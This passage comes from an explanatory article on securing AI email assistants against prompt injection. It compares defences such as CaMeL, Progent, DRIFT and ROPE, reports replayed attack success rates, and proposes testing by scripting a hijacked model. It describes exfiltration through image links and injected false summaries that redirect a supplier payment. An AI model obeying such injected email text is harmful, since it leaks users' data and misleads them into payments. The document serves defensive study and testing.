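CaMeL also has trouble with requests whose steps can't be planned in advance. Kang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an assistant to complete every item on a to-do list in an email. They argue that the only secure way to support this is for the user to mark the email as trusted, which gives the email's author control of the assistant. But if a design blocked all influence from outside text, the assistant in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example would ignore a genuine approval.

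Asking the user helps in such cases because the user often knows things the assistant cannot check. For example, a user who spoke to the department head that morning knows whether the approval is real. The software should display the message's actual recipient and contents, since a hijacked model could describe them falsely. It should also ask rarely, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

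### Working attacks against three defences

Damianakis and Psounis tested three defences that limit an assistant's actions. Progent controls the assistant's privileges, DRIFT combines rules that change with a step that isolates injections, and ROPE enforces rules based on where text came from. For each AgentDojo case that AUTOPI had broken on Qwen3.6-35B, they reran one successful attack, unchanged, once against each defence.

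In the 351 cases where all three defences could be compared, the attacks succeeded again in 7.7% with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE, or about 27, 9 and 29 cases. Without a defence, most would probably have succeeded again, since Qwen ran on its least random setting.

The defences lowered benign utility by 18 to 32 percentage points, so the assistant failed at many tasks it could otherwise have completed. Some attacks may have failed for the same reason, since an assistant that can't finish an ordinary bank transfer may not be able to finish the attacker's either.

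AUTOPI had not adapted its attacks to these defences, so the rates against a determined attacker could be much higher. Damianakis and Psounis cite some evidence that they would stay low. In an earlier test, AutoDojo, which revises its attacks, succeeded less than 10% of the time against each of the three defences. But AutoDojo is only one attacker, and it doesn't support the office workspace. The replay included workspace attacks, but the comparison of the three defences covers only the other environments. Someone building an email assistant would need to test the defences in the workspace too.

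### Testing by assuming the model obeys the attacker

Rewording an injection can't properly test a design such as CaMeL, because its protection doesn't depend on whether the model follows the injection. A better starting point is David C's description of the worst outcome of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

A tester can simulate a successful injection without finding one. The tester lets the application read an outsider's email, then replaces the model with a script that requests harmful actions, such as forwarding private messages, deleting mail, changing the assistant's settings or displaying an image whose address contains stolen data. The tester records which requests the application carries out, which it blocks and which it shows to the user. The script should also request sequences of actions, since two actions that are each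 permitted may cause harm together.

With CaMeL, the tester would replace only the reading model with a script, because the planning model should never see outside text. The script would return the most harmful value the program accepts, such as the attacker's address where the program expects Priya's. The tester would also confirm that outside text can't reach the planning model, for example through an error message.

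The table applies this reasoning to some possible designs for the email assistant.

| Design | What a hijacked model could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Read, send and delete any mail | Nothing |
| No sending or deleting after reading outside mail | Write a false summary; leak data through a link or image if the application displays it | Automatic replies |
| Sending only to saved contacts, no deleting | Write a false summary; send private mail to the wrong contact | Automatic replies to new people |
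| User approves every message sent or deleted | Write a false summary; do anything that the user approves by mistake | Time and attention |
| CaMeL with a policy on recipients | Write a false summary; supply false values that the policy accepts | Tasks that depend on instructions in emails |

This kind of test covers unknown attacks as well as known ones, because its result doesn't depend on how the attacker took control. If the application blocks every route for sending data out, a new technique for hijacking the model can't create a new one. The test doesn't produce an attack success rate, so a developer needs other tests to learn how often the model would be hijacked.

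The result also depends on how complete the tester's list of actions is, and the list may leave out less obvious ones such as displaying an image. The software that enforces the limits can contain ordinary bugs, so it needs conventional security testing as well.

### What the limits leave open

Every restricted design in the table still allows a false summary. Kang and colleagues point out that system-level rules offer little protection when an attacker doesn't need to change which tools the assistant uses or where data goes. For example, an attacker might only want to put misinformation or a phishing link into the summary of an email. In CaMeL, the model that reads the email also writes the summary. The interpreter can check who may see the summary, but not whether it is accurate.

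A false summary can still lead to serious harm, because the user may act on it. For example, text planted in a supplier's email could make the assistant report that the supplier has changed its bank account, and the user could then pay the next invoice into the attacker's account. The assistant would have used no forbidden tool, and asking for the user's approval wouldn't have helped, because the user made the payment deliberately.

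The developer can make this less likely by showing the sender's address next to each summary, disabling links from unknown senders and warning users to confirm payment details by phone. Checking the summary itself is much harder, because the user would have to read the original email or rely on a second model that the same email might also mislead.
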